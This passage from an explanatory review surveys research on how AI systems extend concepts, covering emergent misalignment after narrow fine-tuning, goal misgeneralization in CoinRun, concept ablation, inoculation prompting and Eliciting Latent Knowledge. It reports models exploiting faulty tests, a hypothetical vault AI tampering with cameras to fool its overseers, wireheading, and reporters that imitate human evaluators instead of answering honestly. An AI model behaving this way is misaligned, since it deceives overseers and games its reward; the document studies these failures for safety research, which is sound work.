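Li and colleagues have better evidence against a single direction for misalignment. They extracted directions from Olmo-3.1-32B after training it on medical advice, financial advice or insecure code. The medical and financial directions had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the medical and insecure-code directions had almost no similarity. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%.

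These results rule out a uniform change of character but are compatible with the inference account. A model could infer a careless or malicious author and still apply that inference more strongly to questions like the ones it trained on. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports this possibility. It trained models under instructions to play a particular character, and the new behaviour spread more widely if earlier training had made that character respond more like the model's usual assistant. For example, a habit of exploiting faulty tests stayed mostly with a "Competitor" character without that earlier training, but appeared almost equally often elsewhere with it.

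### Lacking a concept and following another

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may be unable to recognise coins, or it may recognise them and go to the right anyway. The two agents can behave identically, but to pursue the coin, the first would have to learn to recognise it, while the second would have to use a representation it already has.

One way to tell them apart is to retrain only a network's last layer on examples where the two features disagree. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tried this on pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour usually matched the label. The original network misclassified every picture in its worst group, but its activations contained nearly all the information needed to classify the digits by shape, so it had learned the shape without relying on it for its answers.

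This worked if the misleading feature didn't always match the label, or if the intended feature wasn't much more complicated. *Freeze then Train* (2022) adds the theoretical condition that the intended feature must predict the label with considerably less noise than the misleading one. CoinRun is a harder case because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. The critic's estimates show that it didn't value the coin separately, but they don't show whether the network could recognise the coin. Researchers could find out by training a probe on the network's activations to detect a coin away from the wall.

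In language models, changing only the form of a question gives more direct evidence. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were when the same questions came with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The model must still have been able to recognise a harmless answer, because it gave one so reliably to the plain questions, but the code format made it answer on some other basis.

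Asking the model about itself is less reliable. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than they had before fine-tuning, and that the ratings changed back after further training. This suggests that the models kept the concept of harm, but a model that has learned to give alarming answers may also give them when asked about itself.

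The speed of relearning can also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced an apparently quick recovery from misalignment largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. A few good examples had seemed enough to undo the misalignment, as if the old behaviour had been there all along. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

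### Whether more data would remove the ambiguity

One could object that these experiments used training data that were too narrow, and that real systems learn from far more varied data. Results from CoinRun support this objection if the data vary in the right way. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost 20% of a level learned to find them anywhere.

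More training data doesn't help by itself. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, which could generate as many different levels as needed, but every level had its coin at the far right. Even when the relevant feature does vary, it may have to vary a lot. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the area was quite large.

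Language models already learn from varied text, including many examples of programmers who write bad code but don't admire dictators. This variety hasn't prevented emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose original training data differed in how they portrayed AI, including one with extra examples of well-behaved systems. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

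Adding good examples to the fine-tuning data works better, but it can leave a new ambiguity. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, the insecure answers were all code and the helpful ones all conversation, so subject and format always matched, like the expressions and captions in the happy-face example. An ordinary question in a code-like format combines the subject of one group with the format of the other. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to such questions 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time.

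Their recipe experiment tested a closer match. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to questions about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The fine-tuning examples were all recipes, so they didn't show whether fish should matter in other conversations. To some extent, the model acted as if the difference between recipes and conversation were irrelevant, which is how Ord's nearest-neighbour rule treats a feature that has never varied.

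More good data can reduce even these conditional effects. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, 0.41% of its answers in the code format were misaligned. That was about ten times the rate without the format, but far below the rates from the mixtures.

Varied training data can also favour the broad reading. Nadaf kept the amount of bad data the same but spread it over four subjects, and broad misalignment increased. This inference is reasonable, because an assistant that gives bad answers in several unrelated fields is more likely to be generally careless or malicious than one that does so in only one.

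Designers have to know which feature to vary before they can collect examples that separate two readings. The chest X-ray collection had labels for 14 conditions but none for drains until a radiologist added them to part of it. CheXpert, another large collection, also comes without drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate network to find the drains and left out the X-rays on which that network was unsure.

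## What methods make a system extend a concept as its designers intend?

Designers who don't know which feature to vary can have the system look for alternative interpretations of the concept itself. Armstrong splits this task into two stages, taken from *Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022). The system first produces several interpretations that fit its training data but differ on new cases. Then the system or its designers choose among them.

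### Producing candidate readings

Lee and colleagues' main example is a classifier whose labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognise either the animal or the ground. Training several classifiers separately doesn't help much, because they all tend to learn whichever feature is simplest. Lee and colleagues instead train one network with two or more "heads", which are final parts that each give their own answer based on the same activations. They also use unlabelled photographs from the new setting, including some cows on sand and camels on grass. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

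- each head's error on the labelled pictures;
- λ₁ times the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures;
- λ₂ times the difference between the proportions of cows and camels in each head's answers and the proportions the designers expect.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. The last term stops a head from classifying every unlabelled picture as a cow.

The mutual information penalty is as heavy when the two heads give opposite answers for every unlabelled picture as when one copies the other, because in both cases one head's answer determines the other's. Rewarding disagreement would instead favour opposite answers, even though the heads would still be relying on the same feature.

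As with the captioned faces, four rules fit the labels if animal and ground are the only features.

| Picture | Go by the animal | Go by the ground | "Cow" only if both fit | "Cow" if either fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel |

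If the four kinds of picture are equally common in the unlabelled data, a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by ground give each of the four possible pairs of answers a quarter of the time, so their mutual information is zero. It is about 0.12 bits for the last two rules in the table, and about 0.31 bits for any other pair of different rules. The penalty is therefore lowest for the two readings that people would think of, although nobody told the network about animals or ground.

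Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled pictures, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the intended feature was the vehicle. Earlier methods did no better than guessing on a test set without this correlation, but the new method was right more than 75% of the time. In another test, the labelled photographs showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. The method scored 82.4% on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate, compared with 34.8% for a pair of separately trained networks.

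The results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0%. An older method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it using labels for the misleading feature, but only 40.6% when they tuned it without those labels.

The method needs unlabelled pictures in which the features conflict, and Aligned AI found that it works best if they conflict in about half of the pictures. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The animal head and the ground head then give the same answer for the other 90%. If each head answers "cow" half of the time, their mutual information is about 0.53 bits, and it would be zero only if their answers differed for half of the pictures. The penalty therefore pushes them to give different answers for ordinary cows on grass as well.

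### The happy-face benchmark

Aligned AI's happy-face benchmark measures how few mixed pictures, in which the expression and caption disagree, a method needs to separate the two features. In its labelled pictures, expressions and captions always match. A known proportion of its unlabelled pictures are mixed, and its test set contains all four combinations of expression and caption equally often. The system has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for captions. A system that learned only to read captions would get every caption and half of the expressions right, averaging 75%, so only higher scores are evidence that a system has separated the two features.

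Aligned AI reported that its method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mixed, and averaged about 90% as the proportion varied from zero to 30%. The company presented these as the best results so far, but it had also designed the benchmark.

One reader objected that the task is a form of clustering. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and build the two classifiers by assigning the other two groups in different ways. The reader didn't expect this method to win the benchmark, but clustering is a fair description of the problem.

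### Collecting the coin

Armstrong and his co-authors applied Aligned AI's proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to the game in which agents had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. *CoinRun* describes an agent that explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate rewards. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

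A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate reward and choose the one for the coin. After further training on the chosen reward, the ACE agent collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent and 55.50% for a policy of always moving right. In one level, the ordinary agent stayed away from a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them.

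Armstrong and his co-authors call this more than a fourfold improvement, but they compare only the margins by which the two agents beat the simple policy. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. They give no result for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it's hard to know whether the misses come from the game's difficulty or from errors in the candidate reward. The figures also come from the method's developers, and outsiders can't easily check them because the algorithm is proprietary.

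*Goal Misgeneralization* found that moving the coin around during training also works. This method is simpler, but it requires designers to realise in advance that the coin's position matters, whereas with ACE they only have to recognise the right interpretation when they see it.

### Asking about the disputed cases

Once a system has several readings of a concept, asking people about cases where the readings disagree is usually the way to choose one with the least work. Lee and colleagues add up the differences between the heads' answers for each unlabelled picture, have people label the pictures with the highest totals, and keep the head that gets the most of them right. Labelling a cow on grass would not help them choose, because every head gives the same answer.

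In the test with digits and vehicles, one label was enough to find the better head. In the version of the bird test where birds and backgrounds always matched, four labels gave better results than two other methods achieved with 128. People can sometimes choose between heads without labelling anything new, by looking at which part of a training picture each head relies on. If the picture shows a smiling face with the word "happy" on it, one head might rely on the mouth and the other on the word.

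This procedure always returns one of the heads, even if none of them has learned the intended concept. For example, designers might want to detect happiness but get one head that classifies pictures by caption and another that classifies them by brightness. One label may be enough to choose between the two heads, but the designers would need more to discover that both are wrong.

Armstrong told AXRP that asking people is "more of a practical stopgap for current systems" and that it ultimately won't work. One problem is that a system may have to ask about concepts that people lack. He would like the system to rule out some interpretations of its goal by itself, starting with those that amount to wireheading, in which a system takes control of the measurement of its own reward. He gives 40% odds that a formula can define wireheading well enough to exclude it without specifying much about human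 values. A system with this formula could reject the interpretation "produce videos of happy people" without asking anyone.

### Acting cautiously across readings

If nobody can say which reading is right, the system can look for actions that do reasonably well on all of them. Armstrong and his co-authors also tested a "prudent" agent in CoinRun that maximised the average of the two candidate rewards without getting the person's answer. It collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. Averaging suits this game because an agent can often both collect the coin and reach the right-hand end.

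An average gives much less protection when the readings compete for resources. Suppose a system has ten units of resources to divide between making people happy and making videos of happy people. If it spends x units on people, the two rewards are R₁ = x and R₂ = 10 − x. Their average is 5 however the system divides the resources. If each unit spent on videos counted for 1.1 instead of 1, the average would be highest when the system spent everything on videos.

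Armstrong's sum of logarithms, which split resources equally between human flourishing and paperclips, avoids this:

log R₁ + log R₂ = log x + log(10 − x).

The slope of this sum is 1/x − 1/(10 − x), which is zero at x = 5, so each reading gets five units. With natural logarithms, the sum is about 3.22 for an equal division and 2.20 for a nine-to-one division. The sum falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the best division always gives both readings a share. Counting each video unit as 1.1 would add the constant log 1.1 to the sum and leave the best division unchanged.

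Armstrong defends such compromises by pointing out that people usually get diminishing returns from the things they value. Most people have never worked out how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, and they could give many different answers. But few of those answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people. Similarly, he thinks many different trade-offs between liberty and freedom from pain would produce very good worlds.

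This argument is good when all the readings describe something people value, but in the example, half the resources go to useless videos. The result also depends on how the system counts readings. If it treats colour videos and black-and-white videos as separate readings, each of the three readings gets a third of the resources, and the share for actual people falls from 5 units to about 3.3. Caution therefore works better after the system or its designers have removed as many bad readings as they can.

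The method still fails if one reading is the negative of the other, as with Filan's half-full bank account, because any gain on one reading is an equal loss on the other. Armstrong conceded that more Bayesian approaches don't really work for strictly opposed values either. His more serious example was a utility function that values extreme suffering, which is very difficult to combine with one that values human happiness.

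### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to prevent language models from learning an unwanted interpretation. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tested a method that removes chosen internal features while a model learns a new task.

Researchers first fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations before and after. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the difference, or look for directions with a sparse autoencoder. They read the texts that produce especially high or low values along each direction and select the directions that seem to represent an unwanted concept. In a model trained on insecure code, some of the selected directions responded to text about violence, illegal activities or secrets.

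Next, they fine-tune the model with these directions removed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the operation as

h ← h − QQᵀh,

where h is the vector of activations and the columns of Q are directions of length one at right angles to each other. With a single direction w, this becomes h − (w·h)w. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The removal applies both when the network computes its answer and when training calculates how to change the weights. Using the removed directions therefore can't reduce the error, and training has to find another solution. Afterwards, engineers can run the finished model without removing anything.

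The method, which removes directions that people have selected, made emergent misalignment about 18 times less frequent in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and six times less frequent in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. This is a better result than Nadaf's, where removing misalignment directions during fine-tuning also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour. A model that had learned less would also be less misaligned, so kh4dien and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples for comparison. At the same level of insecure coding, the models with the directions removed were much less misaligned. Removing random directions, or just the largest ones, worked less well than removing the selected ones.

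In another experiment, each example contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. Both questions supported the same choice throughout training, but not in the test. For some pairs of topics, removing the concepts behind the unwanted question raised test accuracy from almost zero to almost 100%. The method failed when one question was about subject–verb agreement and the other about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't find separate directions for these similar grammatical concepts.

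kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge that the model might find another way to represent a removed concept, or learn a different unwanted reading that nobody anticipated. They also think that examples of good behaviour would probably work better against emergent misalignment, when developers can get them.

Another method, preventative steering, adds a direction for the unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning instead of removing it. A reader of kh4dien and colleagues' post remarked that the two approaches have similar outcomes. One possible explanation is that a model can't reduce its training loss by learning to use a direction that is always removed, and doesn't need to learn a trait that the steering already supplies.

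### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the trait the model should not learn. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

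In their explanation, fine-tuning reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. Suppose the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001. This adds about 6.9 to the error, so training pushes the model strongly to change. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the answer adds only about 0.1. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, but the capitals are still unexpected.

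The same method works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow perceives malice in the data, and that the prompt already accounts for this malice, so the model doesn't need to become more malicious in general.

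Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect in four other settings. In one, they asked for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, so that the model wouldn't learn to write such code unasked. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning prevented it better afterwards, so developers can use this to choose a prompt in advance.

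The prompt has to describe the trait. A prompt about subtle errors in code worked against emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors had no effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as mentioning Spanish, while "You are Alice" was weaker than mentioning capitals. Side effects are also hard to predict. The instruction about Spanish interfered somewhat with learning to use capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in the smaller model.

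A more serious weakness is that the trait can come back. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt concerning only the security of the model's code could still make an inoculated model broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models under several harmless system prompts. The method seems to make the unwanted reading depend on context rather than remove it, so developers who test a model only with its usual prompt could easily miss it.

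Both concept ablation and inoculation require someone to identify the unwanted reading beforehand, although the description doesn't have to be complete. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers to requests with a special trigger and 6,000 secure answers to requests without it. A prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" largely prevented the trigger from causing misalignment, so developers would not need to know the exact token. But developers looking at a list of odd musical tastes would see no reason to warn the model about malice. The researchers knew what to write because earlier work had found misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Concept ablation gives developers a better chance of discovering the problem, since they can inspect what fine-tuning has changed, but they still have to recognise that a direction is unwanted.

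### Preserving a goal through each change

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised a more general objection. As Armstrong summarised it for AXRP, Soares expects a "left turn", after which a system's capabilities generalise much more easily than its values. If so, a method that works on today's systems could fail when it becomes most important, because the system would understand new situations without extending its goals properly to them.

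Armstrong partly agrees. He thinks of a gain in capability as a change, usually an improvement, in the system's world model. If the model changes but the goal keeps its old definition, he expects the result to "go hideously wrong", so he proposes extending the goal whenever the model changes. A method then has to preserve safety only across the next change, not in every possible environment, because the system can use a different method afterwards. Imperfect methods can therefore be useful, and two of them may together handle a change that neither could handle alone.

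This requirement is more achievable, but errors can still accumulate. If each change independently has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred changes. Going back to the original training cases at each step, as Armstrong recommended for the red cubes, should help. He also recognises that the system could try to manipulate a separate detector for changes in the environment, so he wants the safeguard to be part of the learning process.

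Most later tests on large models cover a single round of fine-tuning, including the concept ablation and inoculation experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a test that comes closer to the situation Soares described. In this test, AI systems devised methods for correcting ten known alignment failures. The best methods reduced these failures significantly, and they also worked on a separate benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed for. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

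A correction can carry over to a larger model, which is encouraging. But the larger models didn't necessarily have a different ontology, and the developers had specified all ten failures in advance. Soares is mainly concerned about failures that first appear in the more capable system.

In 2026, Armstrong informally tried a different test, based on the story that Diogenes held up a plucked chicken after Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped. In Armstrong's version, Diogenes was gripping "a small pale fellow" by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. Claude Fable 5 answered that the fellow was clearly human. Its response mentioned the similarity to the original story and recommended using a chicken instead, but didn't raise the possibility that the fellow was already a chicken. This was a single prompt, and it could have fooled many people too. But a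 system that takes a description at face value won't look for other interpretations, however good it is at choosing among them.

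## How can people find out what a system's concept covers when they lack that concept?

When a classifier has two readings of "cow", its designers can look at a photograph of a cow on sand and say which is right, because they can see both the animal and the ground. A capable system will probably also use concepts that nobody has named, and these can splinter too. Suppose a hospital system judges whether patients are recovering by a pattern in several thousand blood measurements, and a new drug splits that pattern into two that no longer occur together. The system could list the measurements in each pattern, but no doctor would know which pattern to call recovery.

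The hospital could let the system find a question that doctors understand. The doctors would then depend on the system to choose the question well, even though they meant to use the question to check what the system had learned.

People are more likely to lack a system's concepts in some areas than in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an informal essay, argues that advanced systems will probably keep our concepts of everyday things such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. In physics and mathematics, it argues, systems are likely to replace our concepts with more useful ones, as physicists have replaced those of the ancient Greeks. Systems may also invent concepts for a particular task, as people invented the concept of a pawn for chess.

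The prediction about dogs applies only to a system that already identifies dogs correctly. Happiness, death and fairness don't fit neatly into any of these groups.

### Describing a concept in shared terms

The problem is milder when both sides use the same words but mean different things by them. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, give the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and little text, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. If the person then asks for something less childish, the system may change the wrong thing.

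Subramonyam and colleagues want the system to describe its interpretation of a concept so that people can correct it directly. The description lists the attributes the system treats as relevant, such as colour and typography, with their preferred values, constraints and relative importance. A person can then point out that the list omits the amount of text, or that readability matters more than originality.

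Such a description could reveal a difference before any case exposes it. If a hospital system described "alive" as "having a heartbeat", doctors could object without waiting for the first patient on a ventilator. But the description has to be accurate, and Subramonyam and colleagues explicitly don't assume that it reflects the model's internal state. It also has to use attributes that people can name, and the doctors have none for the pattern in the blood.

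### The guarded diamond

People can also have a good concept but be unable to tell whether it applies. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the sensors and machines that protect the diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, receives video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

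Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. The system might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still appear to show the real diamond. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want to avoid having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

To predict the video correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when they can't tell.

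### Translating and simulating

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. People have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there.

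One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches these points for the diamond and converts its position into the human terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If z is the predictor's internal state, v the video and a the actions, their answers are

direct translator: f(z)

human simulator: the answer y with the highest P_H(y | v, a),

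where f converts the predictor's variables into human ones and P_H stands for the probabilities a person would assign.

If people judge every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. When a plan is good enough to fool people, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. Mistakes in the labels give the simulator a lower error. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and mistake the same kind of fake for the diamond in 20 of them. A perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 980.

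"The diamond is there" and "a person would believe the diamond is there" match in training, just as the smiles and captions did. Designers could separate smiles from captions by labelling a gloomy face captioned "happy". To separate the two reporters, they would need correct labels for cases in which people are fooled, but people label those cases wrongly.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test proposed solutions by trying to construct a case in which each would fail. One proposal is for a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred gets it right, but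 it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

AI assistants could help people learn such facts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are safe and honest, but still see a problem with the resources this would take. Training a network to predict well can take far fewer resources than producing explanations that people understand. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. With the same resources, a predictor could therefore still use facts that the assistants haven't managed to teach people.

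A more ambitious proposal is to search for the change to people's model that would most improve its predictions, and have people label the videos using the improved model. Ideally, this would teach them about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the model that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people who adopted it would no longer know how to label the videos. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. This is de Blanc's problem, except that people have to translate their own concepts into the new model.

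Christiano and colleagues still see some hope. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, together with the part that turns the simulation into video, we might take a long time to match its variables with everyday objects. But once we found the right match, it could be obvious that it was right. This seems plausible for diamonds, because people could check a proposed match against thousands of ordinary scenes. And if the diamond's location is a natural latent, the predictor's state must determine it. But Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right match in any model, and they don't have one.

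### Rewarding something other than correct answers

Designers could also try to favor the translator over the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer for every plan that people would find equally convincing, while a translator's answer also depends on what happens off camera.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. Suppose a person who saw the video would give a 5% chance that the diamond is fake. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state to generate random numbers and answer "fake" 5% of the time. Its answers would vary with the state without containing any information about the diamond. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's variables, then so is this trick, and preferring simple or fast reporters doesn't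 exclude it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result about training by feedback. They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations)

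for every other answer y′, where P_A stands for the agent's probabilities. For example, a weather system that receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind can honestly answer that the sun was shining and still be wrong.

Rewarding correct answers may not produce an honest agent, even though in suitable environments a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the people or programs evaluating the answers make mistakes in a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs as well as possible under the training reward will imitate the evaluation. They also prove that training may produce an imitator even if the evaluation is perfect during training, as long as it would be wrong in some situation outside the training set. This second theorem assumes that the training procedure does not favor any agent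 over others that do equally well.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Real training procedures do favour some solutions over others, and the theorem doesn't give a probability that they will favour the imitator. It shows that perfect feedback doesn't rule out the imitator, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The result is still discouraging in one respect, because it holds even when the agent and its developers use the same variables, as Friedl and colleagues assume. They leave ontology mismatch to later work and note that it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something the agent's model doesn't contain.

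The theorem covers only training strategies that depend on an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's activations, such as truth probes. Designers have to fit a truth probe to statements that people have labelled, so it could find a direction for "people would believe this" rather than "this is true". The directions that probes find can also reverse during a conversation, so good results on familiar statements are weak evidence that a probe will work on unfamiliar ones.

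### What an honest reporter would leave open

Even if designers somehow obtained a direct translator, they would still have to ask which translation it uses. Imagine that the vault's system takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it in the same shape from other carbon atoms. One version of f tracks the original atoms, and another checks for a diamond of the right shape. Both fit every training case, but they give different answers about whether the diamond is still in the vault.

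Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions with unambiguous answers. This restriction is sensible for detecting theft, but concept extrapolation is largely about the ambiguous cases it excludes.

An honest reporter would still be very useful here, because people could ask it separately whether the original atoms are in the vault and whether a diamond of that shape is there. If it answered no to the first question and yes to the second, they would know that their concept had splintered and could decide which meaning they cared about. People can ask these questions because they already have words for atoms and shapes, but the doctors can't ask similar questions about the pattern in the blood because they have no word for either half of it.

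New instruments don't necessarily give people the missing concept. Friedl and colleagues recount that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and that Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846, about one degree from its calculated position. Galle knew what he was looking for because he already had the concept of a planet. But people can receive all the laser measurements a drone navigates by and be unable to make sense of them.

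### Detecting a gap in the human list

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues' *Concept frustration* (2026) aims to detect when a human list of concepts lacks something that a network uses. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes locations by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving closer to one pole always means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean brings them closer to both. The two distances don't make sense together until the person adds a third concept, depth.

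Parisini and colleagues look for such conflicts by training three small networks on the activations of a larger one. The first, a concept bottleneck model, estimates a list of human concepts and bases its answer only on those estimates. It provides a direction q for each listed concept. The second, a sparse autoencoder, provides a dictionary of directions d that nobody has named. The third predicts the answer without restrictions and shows which differences between activations matter for the task.

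For each set of activations, let p be the third network's probability of a "yes" answer, and let g be its gradient, a vector that points in the direction in which the network's output rises fastest. The matrix F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over cases where p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so it mostly reflects cases the network finds difficult. The similarity of two directions u and v is

s(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv).

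It lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if moving along either direction tends to change the answer in the same way. Two listed concepts q₁ and q₂ are "frustrated" by a dictionary direction d if

s(q₁, q₂) · s(q₁, d) · s(q₂, d) < 0.

For example, suppose the two listed concepts, q₁ and q₂, have a similarity of −0.3, while a direction d has a similarity of 0.5 with q₁ and 0.6 with q₂. The listed concepts push the answer in opposite ways, yet both resemble d, so d is a conflicting direction. The pair's score is the largest value of |s(q₁, d) · s(q₂, d)| among the conflicting directions, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if d is the only one. If no direction conflicts, the score is zero.

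The measure can't find every missing concept. If the third network's gradient pointed the same way in every case, all the similarities would be 1 or −1 and their signs could never conflict. So the score would be zero for a task where the answer depends on one fixed combination of activations, even if people had no name for that combination.

### Results of the measure

Parisini and colleagues first simulated a treasure search 50 times on a flat Earth and 50 times on a round one, leaving depth off the list of concepts. The average score was 0.198 for the round Earth, where depth affects both distances, and 0.126 for the flat one, where it affects neither. Ordinary geometric similarity, which doesn't depend on the task, didn't distinguish the two worlds. But the flat Earth's score was well above zero, so a single score is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

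They then used two real datasets, one of 28,000 news headlines, some sarcastic, and one of 887 photographs of gulls and terns. For each dataset, they compared a model with two listed concepts to one with three, and measured the frustration between the first two concepts.

| Task | Two listed concepts | Third concept | Score with two | Score with three | Accuracy with two | Accuracy with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
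| Detect sarcasm | positive sentiment, negative sentiment | intensity of sentiment | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Tell gulls from terns | white upperparts, gull-like shape | solid wing pattern | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Adding the third concept lowered the score in both tasks, but the reductions were barely statistically significant (p = 0.0488 for each). The gains in accuracy were not significant. Each comparison used ten training runs, and any two of these shared most of their data, so even the significant results are less certain than the p-values imply. For sarcasm, the typical reduction was only about 0.003, so a few runs account for most of the difference between the averages.

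The researchers also knew beforehand which concept was missing. They chose three human concepts whose correlations conflict, removed one and showed that restoring it reduced the conflict. This is a reasonable first test, but it doesn't show that people can use the measure to find a concept they have never had. In the hospital, it might give doctors an unnamed direction that conflicts with two of their diagnoses. The doctors would still have to work out what patients with high values along that direction have in common. A different random seed might also produce a different dictionary.

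### Concepts that agree on every familiar case

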